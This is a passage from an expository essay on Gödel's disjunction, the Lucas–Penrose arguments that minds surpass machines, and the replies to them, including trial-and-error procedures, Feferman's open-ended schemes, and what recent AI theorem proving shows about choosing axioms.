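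Wrigley concludes that the mathematician lacks this ability, and therefore that some arithmetical statements are absolutely undecidable, although nobody could identify one even in principle. This conclusion does not imply mechanism, because K could lack some arithmetical truths and still not be the output of any program.

### Whether K is a definite set

Many philosophers and logicians accept Gödel's disjunction even if they reject the arguments that minds surpass machines. Leon Horsten and Philip Welch, who edited a 2016 collection of essays on the disjunction, reported a consensus that Gödel's argument for it is definitive. Avron disputes this, noting that three chapters of their book criticize the disjunction.

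Avron objects that the mathematics establishes something weaker. By Tarski's theorem, for every set S of arithmetical sentences, S differs from T or no formal theory proves exactly the sentences in S. Getting Gödel's disjunction from this requires taking S to be K, which is legitimate only if there is a definite set of humanly provable sentences. Whether there is such a set is not a mathematical question, so on Avron's view mathematics alone cannot establish the disjunction. The proof in EAT does not answer this objection, because its axioms already treat K as definite. For example, they assume that for every sentence A, either KA or ¬KA is true.

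Avron also applies the argument to "all propositions that can be proved in some sound formal theory". Adding any true sentence to Q as an axiom gives a sound theory, so this set contains every arithmetical truth. Therefore no program can list the set, even though for each member there is a program that prints it. This example shows nothing about minds. For Gödel's disjunction to be more informative, K must be what some mind could prove.

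It is unclear how far to idealize that mind. Shapiro agrees that any discussion of the question needs some idealization but doubts that there is a sharp and stable notion of what an idealized human could know. Giving the mathematician a longer life and a better memory may seem harmless, because Turing made similar idealizations about machines. But a mathematician who could also complete infinitely many calculations could settle every Π1 sentence by checking every number, and all of arithmetic by repeating the process, so mechanism would be false by stipulation.

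Timothy Williamson argues that there is no principled place to stop, and that every mathematical truth is provable in principle. This would rule out absolutely undecidable statements, so by Gödel's disjunction no program could list K. But it would not follow that any mind surpasses every machine. Each truth might be provable by some possible mathematician even if no single mathematician could prove them all, and each of these mathematicians might be equivalent to a program.

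The phrase "the human mind" hides this difference. Solomon Feferman wrote that hardly any mathematicians would consider it a mathematically clear concept, and Williamson called Gödel's use of it "dangerously misleading". Avron observes that authors commonly compare *the* idealized mind with *a* machine, which assumes that all idealized minds would prove the same things. Actual mathematicians have disagreed about what counts as a proof. From the Greeks to Gauss, almost all of them rejected completed infinities, which Gödel accepted. Gödel's disjunction is itself an example, because Gödel considered it proved and Feferman did not.

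A weaker version of the disjunction survives these objections. Tarski's theorem applies to every set, so the disjunction is true for each precise set that K might stand for, but the choice of set determines which half is true. If K contains just the theorems of a particular sound set theory, a program lists K, and the consistency of that theory is absolutely undecidable. If K contains everything that any possible mathematician could prove, and Williamson is right, nothing is absolutely undecidable and no program lists K. Unless something determines which set people mean by "humanly provable", there may be no fact about which half of Gödel's disjunction is true.

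Koellner is also skeptical of the terms of the debate, and thinks that even the assumption that an idealized mind knows every truth of logic is unjustified. But he accepts these terms provisionally to assess the arguments that minds surpass machines.

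## The arguments of Lucas and Penrose that minds surpass machines

Gödel did not claim to have proved which half of his disjunction is true, but the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas did. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that the first incompleteness theorem by itself refutes mechanism. Turing had considered and rejected an argument of this kind in the late 1940s, and Ernest Nagel and James Newman had endorsed one in a popular book on Gödel's proof in 1958. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and added a new one in 1994.

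### Lucas's argument

Let T again stand for a theory. The argument has four premises:

1. Any machine that produces arithmetical statements corresponds to a formal theory T, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce.
2. If the machine is a model of a human mind, T is consistent and includes elementary arithmetic.
3. A consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic does not prove its own Gödel sentence, G_T.
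4. A human mind can see that G_T is true.

The mind can therefore do something that the machine cannot. Since this holds for any machine, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compares his argument to a game in which the mechanist specifies a machine and Lucas responds with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can build a second machine that produces this sentence, but the second machine has a Gödel sentence of its own, and so does a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically. Turing had objected that a person who wins this way has beaten only that one machine. Lucas replies that this is enough, because the mechanist claims that some single machine can do everything a mind can do.

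Premise 3 is the first incompleteness theorem. For premise 1, Lucas argues that a machine has a fixed number of kinds of operation and initial assumptions. One can write these down as rules and axioms, so every run of the machine amounts to a proof. If the machine makes some choices at random, T covers everything it could produce by any permitted choice. The argument is correct for computer programs, since any program that prints sentences can be turned into a formal theory.

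Turing suggested that machines might change in character above a certain level of complexity, as a pile of nuclear fuel does above its critical size. Lucas replies that such a system would have a mind and would no longer count as a machine. Lucas concedes too much here, because even the most complex program has a corresponding theory. His reply also risks making the conclusion true by definition, by refusing to count anything that answers the Gödel question correctly as a machine.

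The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that the machine must follow definite rules to do this, so Gödel's method applies to it too. Gödel's theorem does apply to the set of all statements the machine ever prints. But a machine that can take statements back may settle, in the long run, on a set of statements that no program can list.

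### Whether the mind is consistent

Premise 2 requires the theory that matches a mind to be consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people may be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so Lucas could not produce one that it fails to prove.

Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. People withdraw one of two contradictory statements when they notice the conflict, and they are not willing to assert just anything, whereas every statement is provable in an inconsistent theory. He also considers a machine that stays consistent by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. This machine would accept modus ponens in one case and reject it in another merely to avoid a contradiction, and Lucas thinks we would call a person who did that irrational.

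However, people can reason from inconsistent principles without accepting everything that follows from them. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, lists six distinguished logicians who proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent: Gottlob Frege, Haskell Curry, Church, Quine, Rosser and Per Martin-Löf. Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that these axioms imply that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly if it is not. 0 = 1 was therefore provable from Frege's axioms, but he never asserted it. Mathematicians look for proofs of statements that seem true, so an inconsistency can go unnoticed for a long time.

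Lucas recognizes that even simple arithmetic might turn out to be inconsistent, and says that mathematicians would then revise it. He adds that a mind can properly assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it to think at all. But a program can also remove contradictions when it finds them, and having to assume one's own consistency is not the same as knowing it.

### Whether a mind can see that G_T is true

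If T is consistent, G_T is true, but T can prove this conditional itself if it contains PA. Putnam objected in 1960 that people can in general see no more than this. Lucas (2003), in *Satan stultified*, an article that first appeared in 1968, sets out Putnam's reconstruction of the argument, which includes the following step:

- I can see that, if T is consistent, G_T is true.
- Therefore, if T is consistent, I can see that G_T is true.

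This inference is invalid. Anyone can see that if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then it is true, but it does not follow that if the conjecture is true, anyone can see that it is true.

Quine's system ML shows how premise 4 can fail. Quine ended a 1940 book with a proof of Gödel's theorem for ML, but Rosser later showed that ML was inconsistent. As Raatikainen points out, its Gödel sentence was therefore false, whatever anyone's intuitions were.

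It can also be very hard to find out whether a theory is consistent. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* gives the example of PA with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so this theory is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true until November 2026.

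For example, let C be the sentence "ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above an extendible one." Lücke and Poveda reported in 2026 that nobody knows whether ZFC rules out such a pair. Because C is a Π1 sentence, the Gödel sentence of PA + C is true exactly if C is. To see that this Gödel sentence is true, Lucas would have to settle a question that set theorists have been unable to answer.

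The same reasoning applies to every Π1 sentence. Someone who could always tell whether a theory is consistent could therefore decide every Π1 sentence, which no program can do. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* concludes that the argument cannot start by assuming that people have this ability, because that assumption already implies that people are not machines.

Lucas replies that he does not need to establish T's consistency himself, because the mechanist must vouch for it. Anyone who claims that T is equivalent to Lucas's mind also claims that T is consistent, since no inconsistent theory could be. Lucas can then assert the Gödel sentence G_T, which T does not prove. Or he can ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove G_T. If it can, it is inconsistent and does not match Lucas's mind. If it cannot, it is consistent, so G_T is true and Lucas can assert it.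 Lucas adds that even Satan could not give an answer that saves mechanism.

Lucas's reply works against a mechanist who claims to know that a particular machine is equivalent to Lucas, but it establishes G_T only on the assumption that the mechanist is right. If the mechanist proposes PA + C, Lucas can say "if you are right, C is true, and so is the Gödel sentence". This does not distinguish him from the machine, because PA + C can itself prove that if PA + C is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. To outdo the machine, Lucas would have to assert the Gödel sentence outright, and his only reason to do so is the claim he is trying to refute.

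### A machine that cannot identify itself

The mechanist does not have to name a machine at all. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an article that first appeared in 1967, uses a careful reconstruction of Lucas's argument to make this point. Let S be the set of statements that I can prove, and let S* contain all their logical consequences. Suppose that some program lists a set W such that:

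- (a) I can prove that W includes the axioms of Q.
- (b) I can prove that W is part of S*.
- (c) All of S* is in W.

These assumptions lead to a contradiction:

1. I can prove only truths, so S* is consistent. Since I have just proved this, I can prove that S* is consistent.
2. By (b), I can prove that W is part of S*, and therefore that W is consistent.
3. By (a), I can also prove the arithmetical sentence Con(W).
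4. By (c), W contains Con(W). By the second incompleteness theorem, W is inconsistent.
5. But W is part of S*, which is consistent. This is a contradiction.

Lucas concludes that (c) is false, so no machine can prove everything that I can. Benacerraf points out that (a) or (b) could be false instead. I may be a machine but be unable to prove, from a description of my program, that I can prove everything it proves. In that case I could not prove that I am this machine, even if someone showed me the program. Benacerraf concludes that if I am a machine, I cannot obey Socrates' injunction to know myself.

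Benacerraf also objects that Lucas compares what a person can see informally with what a machine can prove formally. A machine that proves theorems of PA might also go through informal arguments and become convinced of Con(PA). Lucas replies that everything a machine does follows from its program, so all the statements it accepts belong to some larger formal theory. That is correct, but then T in his argument has to be this larger theory. People have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent, but those reasons do not extend to a theory that includes everything a mind-like machine might ever accept.

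Lucas also accuses Benacerraf's mechanist of ω-inconsistency, because the mechanist says that I am some machine, although for each machine there is an argument that I am not that one. But Lucas has such an argument only for machines he can show to be consistent, and if he is a machine, he may be unable to show this for his own program. Reinhardt's proof that mechanism is compatible with EAT confirms that this position is not contradictory.

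Lucas also complains that mechanism is empty if nobody can say which machine I am. But I might find out without being able to prove it mathematically. Raatikainen reports a remark by the philosopher John Burgess that people could discover empirically which theory matches what they can prove. Raatikainen also reports a remark by Kripke that makes it seem less paradoxical not to know one's own program, since discovering it would require separating what one can really prove from what one merely thinks one can prove.

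### A machine that refutes a true accusation

In 1969, in the first of two replies to Lucas, the philosopher David Lewis described what he called Lucas arithmetic. It starts with PA and always allows one to infer, from any set of sentences already obtained, the sentence that expresses the set's consistency. All its theorems are true, but no program can list them. Anyone who could produce all of Lucas arithmetic would therefore not be a machine, but Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas could always tell which sentences belong to it. In *Lucas against Mechanism*, a reply first published in 1970, Lucas (2003) concedes that no mind can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, but says he needs only one of its theorems for each machine he is claimed to be.

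Lewis (1979), in *Lucas against Mechanism II*, points out that what Lucas asserts depends on which machine he is accused of being. What a machine prints may also depend on what people say to it, so one must distinguish what it prints when left alone from what it prints when accused.

For example, suppose that a program M normally prints the theorems of PA. If someone gives it the text of a program and says "this is you", it also prints a sentence meaning that the program's normal output is consistent. When the text is M's own, the sentence means that PA is consistent, which is true but is not part of M's normal output. By Lucas's standard, M has then refuted the claim that it is M, even though the claim is true.

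Lucas could try to avoid this by using the sentence "M's output *when accused of being M* is consistent." But if M responds to the accusation with this sentence, the sentence is part of the output it describes. M's output would then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent and the sentence would be false. If Lucas is M, his own response is false for the same reason. Lewis concludes that Lucas has either a sentence that a machine could produce in the same situation or one that he has no good reason to believe.

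### Penrose's two arguments

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose argued that mathematicians do not find truths with an algorithm that they could know to be sound. This is correct, and Gödel had made essentially the same point in 1951, but mathematicians could still be using an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know, or one that is not sound at all. To rule these out, one would have to assume that people can recognize the consistency of any formal theory. According to Stern's *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, the logician Per Lindström, writing about Penrose in 2001, was among those who found this assumption implausible even for an idealized mind. Penrose went on to propose that the brain uses a physical process that no program can simulate, and looked for it in quantum mechanics.

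Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a second argument that does not assume this ability. Stern reconstructs it from Penrose's 1996 summary. Let "I am F" mean that the formal theory F proves exactly the statements I can prove.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Everything I can prove is true, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". This axiom is true by assumption, so F′ is sound too.
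4. Therefore the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. So this conditional is one of the statements that I can prove.
6. Since I am F, F proves the conditional too. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4.
7. Therefore I am not F. Since F could be any formal theory, I am not a machine.

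This argument relies on two principles about my own reasoning: whatever I can prove is true, and whatever I have proved is something I can prove. It avoids the main objections to Lucas because I do not have to establish that F is consistent by examining its axioms, and I do not have to know which theory I am.

### Believing oneself sound

The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in a 1995 review of Penrose's book that these principles are already contradictory. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague had proved the general result in the 1960s. The contradiction comes from a sentence D equivalent to "I cannot prove D". To avoid the same contradiction, EAT must treat K as a symbol placed in front of formulas.

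The contradiction follows from Penrose's principles alone, whether or not I am a machine, so one could equally use them to refute the claim that I am not a machine. Benacerraf's reconstruction of Lucas has a similar weakness in its first step, where I prove my own consistency. He explains that Gödel's theorem forbids this only for formal theories. But the contradiction about D threatens any reasoner who claims to be able to prove that all their own proofs are correct, including proofs about what they can prove.

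A reasoner can be sound without proving that it is. This is true of Peano arithmetic, and it may be true of people. The second argument fails because it needs mathematicians to have a proof of their own soundness that covers statements about their own proofs.

Stern notes that restricting the principles to arithmetical sentences removes the contradiction but also blocks the argument, because "I am F" and the conditional in step 5 are not arithmetical sentences. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro considered a hierarchy in which each notion of provability applies only to sentences about lower notions. According to Stern, this does not help, because the same problem arises at every level and one never reaches the conclusion that I am not a machine.

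Another way to avoid the contradiction is to replace the principle that I can prove whatever I have proved with F's ability to verify its own proofs. The reasoning then has to take place in F, and I have to know that it does. As Shapiro also observed, this shows only that I cannot both be F and know that I am F, a conclusion Benacerraf had already reached.

### A theory in which truth applies to itself

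Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests Gödel's hope that solving the paradoxes would lead to a refutation of mechanism. He uses a system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth devised by Feferman. DTK has a truth predicate and a predicate K for what the idealized mathematician can prove, and both apply to sentences that contain them.

DTK avoids paradox by also having a predicate for determinate sentences, which are those that are definitely true or false. All arithmetical sentences are determinate, but the liar sentence, which says that it is not true, is not. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, set out its main rules, which include:

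- If the mathematician can prove A, then A.
- If DTK proves A and also proves that A is determinate, then DTK proves that the mathematician can prove A.
- If A is determinate, "A is true" is equivalent to A.

Penrose's argument fails at step 5. To conclude that the mathematician can prove the conditional "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true", one would first have to prove that the conditional is determinate. But one cannot prove this, because "I am F" is about all the sentences that I can prove, including sentences about truth that may not be determinate.

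Like EAT, DTK proves Gödel's disjunction, but Koellner shows that Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. If DTK is correct about arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. Strengthening the principles about K does not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

Stern concludes that no consistent theory of truth seems able to support Penrose's steps. Step 3 requires a rule for inferring "A is true" from A. It also requires that modus ponens lead from true sentences only to true ones, because F′ may use its new axiom in long proofs. If truth also behaves normally for arithmetical sentences, these requirements contradict each other.

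Stern finds theories of truth in which one can prove that no formal theory matches the mathematician. In these theories, "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true. Neither the liar sentence nor its negation is true, so "the liar sentence or its negation" is not true either. Every formal theory that uses ordinary logic proves this sentence, but the mathematician, who proves only truths, does not. The mind therefore differs from every machine by failing to prove a law of logic, whereas Lucas and Penrose argued that it can prove more than any machine. Stern dismisses this proof as exploiting a defect of these theories.

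### Different from every machine, but not necessarily better

Corradini and Galvan see more support for Penrose in DTK than Koellner does. They note that DTK proves that no formal theory F matches K on all sentences. But this statement is not itself determinate, so DTK cannot conclude that it is true. They therefore offer a determinate version, which says that for every F, at least one of the following is the case:

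- The mathematician can prove some determinate sentence outside arithmetic that F does not prove.
- The mathematician can prove some arithmetical sentence that F does not prove.
- F proves some arithmetical sentence that the mathematician cannot prove.

If this is right, mind and machine always differ, but the machine may be better at mathematics. Corradini and Galvan accept this, and add that if the machine is better, no human could know that it is consistent.

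The addition is false as stated. Its proof assumes that a consistent theory proves only true arithmetical sentences, but PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and proves the false sentence ¬Con(PA). The mathematician cannot prove that sentence, yet anyone who knows that PA is consistent can know that this theory is consistent too. The claim is correct if "consistent" is replaced with "sound".

The main result is also open to doubt. Suppose we interpret "the mathematician can prove A" as "DTK proves A and proves that A is determinate, and A is true". The three rules listed above hold under this interpretation, which is similar to the one used to show that EAT is compatible with mechanism. Everything the mathematician can prove is then a theorem of DTK. If DTK is correct about arithmetic, the mathematician can also prove all its arithmetical theorems, so none of the three cases applies when F is DTK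 itself. Unless some other rule of DTK excludes this interpretation, DTK cannot prove that the mind differs from every machine, even in this weaker sense.

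## Whether changing axioms puts mathematicians beyond every algorithm

Mathematicians do not keep to one set of axioms. Algebraic geometers adopted universes, which ZFC cannot prove to exist, and set theorists work with even stronger axioms. This may mean that human mathematics exceeds every formal theory, since mathematicians could always move to a stronger one. Whether it does depends on what "human mathematics" means and on how mathematicians choose their next theory.

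### Three meanings of human mathematics

The phrase can refer to three sets of statements:

- What people have proved so far. This set is finite, so a program can simply print it.
- What an idealized mathematician could prove. This is the set K in Gödel's disjunction, which by assumption is infinite and contains only truths.
- What a community of mathematicians would come to accept. The community can adopt axioms and also withdraw them, as set theorists did with Reinhardt's axiom. The set contains the statements that the community would at some point accept and never withdraw.

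Mathematicians have changed their axioms only finitely many times. For any finite series of choices, however original, some program could have made the same ones, so history alone cannot show that mathematicians exceed every program. The argument still holds when results depend on incompatible axioms, because one can list those results as conditionals, such as "if the continuum hypothesis is true, then …".

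### A computable series of theories is one theory

Suppose a mathematician starts with PA on day 0 and each day adds the statement that the current theory is consistent. Let Tₙ be the theory on day n. No Tₙ proves everything the mathematician will eventually prove, because Tₙ₊₁ proves that Tₙ is consistent and Tₙ does not.

But one program can list all the mathematician's theorems. In round s, the program checks the first s strings of symbols as possible proofs in each of the theories T₀ to T_s, and prints the last line of every proof it finds. If the 5,000th string is a proof in T₇, its last line appears in round 5,000. The mathematician's theorems are therefore the theorems of a single formal theory, which does not prove its own consistency. If the mathematician has a rule for going beyond this theory as well, a longer program can follow the same rule.

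The rule can be far more complicated. It might depend on which theorems have been proved so far, or on how many known results a candidate axiom would simplify. As long as a program can work out each theory from what came before, one program can list everything the theories prove. By Craig's theorem, those statements then follow from a set of axioms for which a program can check whether any given statement is an axiom. Feferman, in *Reflecting on incompleteness*, writes that Gödel's theorems show the inadequacy of single formal systems but also suggest a way to generate larger ones systematically. If a program can generate these systems, the result is again a single formal theory.

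Cheng (2020), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, extends a result by Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose a program takes the description of any theory and, whenever the theory is consistent, prints a sentence that the theory does not prove. Cheng proves that the set A of all sentences the program ever prints is inconsistent. Since a program can list A, we can treat A as a set of axioms and give its description to the original program. If A were consistent, the program would print a sentence that A does not prove. That is impossible, because every sentence the program prints is in A.

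Gödel's construction is one such program. It also produces Gödel sentences for inconsistent theories, and those sentences are false. No program can filter them out, because no program can decide which theories are consistent. Someone who wants to outdo every consistent theory without contradicting themselves must therefore choose the theories in a way that no program could. The argument from changing axioms needs the further premise that mathematicians can do this.

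Mathematicians' choices of axioms would show that minds surpass machines only if they were both non-computable and correct. Coin tosses can produce non-computable choices. Suppose we start with PA and, at each stage, add the current theory's Rosser sentence if the coin lands heads and the sentence's negation if it lands tails. If PA is consistent, every stage is too. Two different infinite series of tosses lead to theories that contradict each other, so each formal theory can match at most one series. A program can list all formal theories, and any particular series has probability 0, so the probability that the result matches any formal theory is also 0. But the Rosser sentence of a consistent theory is true, so the coin will almost certainly add false axioms. The correct choice is to add the Rosser sentence every time, which a program can do.

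### Gödel's objection to Turing

In a note published in 1972, Gödel suggested how the mind might make such choices. Turing's 1936 analysis of calculation assumed that a person calculating by rule needs only finitely many states of mind. Gödel objected that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them and keep acquiring new ones, so the number of states of mind may be finite at each stage but grow without limit. His example was the formation of stronger and stronger axioms of infinity in set theory.

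According to *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020), Turing's paper analyzed only what people can calculate by following rules, and Gödel was wrong to think it was meant to show that all mental procedures are mechanical.

The note is still relevant to the choice of axioms, but growth alone does not put the mind beyond machines. A universal Turing machine has a fixed number of states, yet it can simulate any machine, however many states that machine has, by reading its description from the tape. If a program could work out each stage of the mind's development from the previous one, a single machine could reproduce the whole development. According to Chen's *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022), Hao Wang made a similar reply. Gödel's argument therefore requires the development itself to be non-computable.

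Gödel was looking for methods that are finite but not mechanical because they depend on understanding what abstract concepts mean. He admitted that nobody yet understood the formation of new axioms well enough to define it as a procedure. Kleene dismissed the idea as "pie in the sky", because one must be able to communicate a method completely before anyone uses it. Chen replies that this requirement applies to algorithms, and that Gödel accepted Turing's definition of those. Gödel's idea is coherent, but nobody has described such a method. Large cardinal axioms are weak evidence that one exists, because set theorists have proposed only finitely many kinds and still disagree about which to accept.

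Gödel also told Wang that Turing's argument would be valid if one also assumed that no mind is separate from matter and that the brain works basically like a digital computer. He thought the second assumption very likely but considered the first a prejudice of the time. His case against Turing thus rests on a view about the mind that the incompleteness theorems do not support.

### Machines that learn and make mistakes

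Turing questioned a different assumption, that the machine must never be wrong. In a lecture on 20 February 1947, quoted in KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He wanted a machine that could learn from experience. In a 1948 report he wrote that an infant's mind needs both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. A universal machine already has discipline, the ability to follow instructions. Turing hoped to give machines initiative as well by teaching them, letting them search, and letting them change their own instructions.

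Learning does not by itself take a machine beyond formal theories. If a program determines both how the machine changes its instructions and what lessons it receives, one program can list everything the machine prints. This can fail if the lessons come from a world that no program can predict, but then the cause is the machine's surroundings.

Allowing the machine to make mistakes matters more. The set of everything it prints may then be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem gives no example of a sentence missing from an inconsistent theory. The more interesting set contains only the statements the machine never retracts, just as mathematics excludes the errors that mathematicians retract.

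Turing did not think that machines would make intuition unnecessary. Sieg discusses a letter from around 1940 in which Turing told the mathematician Max Newman that by choosing suitable machines one can approximate truth by provability as closely as one likes. This leaves open how to choose the machines. According to Sieg, both Turing and Gödel thought that the step from one theory to the next is not mechanical, but Turing proposed to investigate it by experimenting with machines that learn.

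### Procedures that can change their answers

Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, defined a fallible procedure exactly. An ordinary decision procedure gives one answer and stops. Putnam considered procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times, with only the last answer counting.

For example, a program can look for positive whole numbers x and y with x² = 61y² + 1. It first outputs "no solution", then tries y = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It changes its answer only at y = 226,153,980, where x = 1,766,319,049 solves the equation. For x² = 61y², the program also starts with "no solution" and never changes it.

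A program can do this for all such equations at once. Savelyev (2024), in *Incompleteness Theorems via Turing Category*, considers programs that assert and withdraw statements, and calls a statement stable if the program asserts it at some point and never withdraws it afterwards. One of Savelyev's examples is a program whose stable statements identify exactly the polynomials with no whole-number roots, a set that no ordinary program can list.

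Every Π1 sentence is equivalent to the statement that a particular equation of this kind has no solution, so a program can also assert each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample to it. Its stable statements are exactly the true Π1 sentences. These include the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal theory that contains Q, so no formal theory proves all the true Π1 sentences without also proving something false. The program is nevertheless very simple and has no insight into any of these theories.

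Changing axioms also doesn't show that mathematicians are beyond every algorithm, because each step might be mechanical even if no program could list the statements a community of mathematicians would eventually accept. If the community only adds axioms by a computable rule, it ends up with one formal theory, but if it also withdraws them by a computable rule, it may not.

However, nobody can tell from the program's behavior which of its current statements are stable. They include Goldbach's conjecture only because the program has not found a counterexample. This is not a proof, so the example does not show that a machine could match K. But mathematicians do not prove their axioms either. Part of the case for large cardinal axioms is that decades of work have not produced a contradiction, and someone who relies on this evidence is in a similar position to the program.

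### Choosing axioms by trial and error

Logicians have also studied procedures that choose axioms this way. In Robert Jeroslow's "experimental logics", as Godziszewski describes them, a program decides whether a text counts as a justification of a formula at a particular time, so a text that counts now may not count later. *Trial and error mathematics* (2018) develops Roberto Magari's "dialectical systems", which formally model a mathematician who revises a theory's axioms while working on it.

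A simple procedure of this kind can find a complete, consistent theory that contains Q, which no ordinary program can do. The procedure lists all the sentences of arithmetic as A₁, A₂, A₃, … and provisionally adds them all to PA. It then searches for contradictions. Whenever it finds that Aₙ contradicts PA together with the current choices for the sentences before Aₙ, it replaces Aₙ with its negation and returns all later sentences to their original form. The choices for the first n sentences change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so every choice eventually becomes final. If PA is consistent, the final choices form a complete, consistent theory.

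However, some of these choices are wrong. If A₁ is ¬Con(PA), for example, the program keeps it forever because it does not contradict PA, even though it is false. Trial and error can eliminate inconsistent axioms, but it does not ensure that the remaining ones are true.

Rosser's form of the first theorem, which assumes only consistency, therefore fails for theories that a program reaches by trial and error. Savelyev proves a version that holds for these theories. If a program asserts and withdraws statements, and the stable statements contain enough arithmetic and satisfy a condition stronger than 1-consistency, one can construct from the program an arithmetical sentence that the stable statements neither prove nor refute.

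If the stable statements are true, a shorter argument shows that they leave something undecided. A formula of arithmetic can express that a program asserts a sentence at some time and never withdraws it afterward. By Tarski's theorem, no such formula can be true of exactly the true sentences. So a machine that learns from its mistakes can go beyond every formal theory, but it still cannot settle on exactly the truths of arithmetic.

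Savelyev's *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems* (2020) applies this kind of result to humanity, whose assertions at any time are whatever most people who consider the question agree on. If the statements that humanity settles on are true and include basic arithmetic, then either some process in the human brain is not computable or there is an arithmetical truth that humanity will never settle on. This version of Gödel's disjunction does not require an idealized mathematician who makes no mistakes. But it assumes that only brains could make the series of assertions non-computable, although random events outside them could do so too. It also depends on what people would agree on if they continued forever, which may be no more definite than K.

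Savelyev notes a further problem for Gödel's original version. If "idealized" means keeping only a reasoner's stable statements, the idealization can turn the output of an ordinary program into a set that no program can list. The non-computability would then result from the idealization and would not be evidence about the reasoner.

### Feferman's open-ended schemes

In *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, Feferman objected to equating the mathematical mind with the set of statements it can prove. He thought an account of mathematical thought should describe the principles people reason with, just as a theory of language explains how people form sentences and not only which sentences are possible. He also argued that formal theories describe these principles badly because each theory has a fixed vocabulary.

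Peano arithmetic has one induction axiom for each formula in the language of arithmetic. But mathematicians accept induction for any meaningful property of numbers, including properties that nobody has defined yet. Feferman therefore proposed open-ended schemes, principles stated for an arbitrary property P that still apply when new vocabulary is added.

Extending induction to new vocabulary can change which arithmetical sentences a theory proves. Suppose PA is extended with a predicate "x is the code of a true sentence of arithmetic" and Tarski's rules for truth. If induction still applies only to the old formulas, the new theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. If it also applies to formulas that contain the new predicate, the theory proves Con(PA). It can argue, for all proofs at once, that the axioms are true and modus ponens preserves truth, so no proof ends in 0 = 1. PA cannot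 express this argument, which needs induction for the new predicate both to show that PA's own induction axioms are true and to cover proofs of any length.

Someone who accepts induction as an open-ended scheme can thus go beyond PA just by acquiring the concept of truth. By Tarski's theorem, truth for the enlarged language cannot be defined within that language, so one can add another truth predicate and repeat the process into the transfinite.

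Feferman suggested, rather speculatively by his own account, that human mathematical thought is "completely constrained by some open-ended schematic formal system", with finitely many principles that never change and a vocabulary that can always grow. Mathematics would then be governed by rules without being tied to a single formal theory. If one language could express every mathematical concept, his proposal would be equivalent to ordinary mechanism. Feferman thought that no language could, citing the steady growth of mathematical concepts since the Greeks and examples that set theory does not capture directly, such as the category of all sets.

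The proposal describes mathematical practice better than a fixed theory does, but it does not show that no program can match mathematicians. If a program generates the new concepts and their rules, everything provable with them again belongs to one formal theory. The schemes are also not enough by themselves. In the example, induction yields Con(PA) only together with Tarski's rules, which are new axioms that someone has to recognize as correct. Feferman allows each new concept to come with such principles, so the question of how mathematicians choose axioms becomes one of how they choose concepts.

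### What AI proofs test

AI systems produced many new proofs in 2025 and 2026, but these are little evidence about the choice of axioms. For example, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released in November 2026 uses only axioms that Lean already had. A program that checked every possible Lean proof in order would eventually have found one too, so the achievement was finding it in a reasonable time. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, discussed in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026), Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length. If this were fast enough, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), language models reproved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*,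 citing only what was available in Euclid's system. The results they cited in different attempts were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those cited in human proofs. The models therefore use a theory differently from people, but this experiment did not allow them to change it.

The system in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) begins with a few logical axioms and modus ponens, and adds to these starting points by keeping useful theorems as lemmas for later proofs. Lemmas make proofs easier to find but do not change which statements are provable. None of these works describes an AI system that proposes a new axiom and argues for it. Generating candidates is easy, since a program can add Con(T) to any theory T. It would be more significant if a system proposed an axiom that set theorists had not considered and persuaded them to accept it by the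 usual standards, such as its consequences. That would show that a program can make at least one such choice well, which would weaken the case that only a mind can make such choices, but it would not show that a program could make every choice that mathematicians would make.
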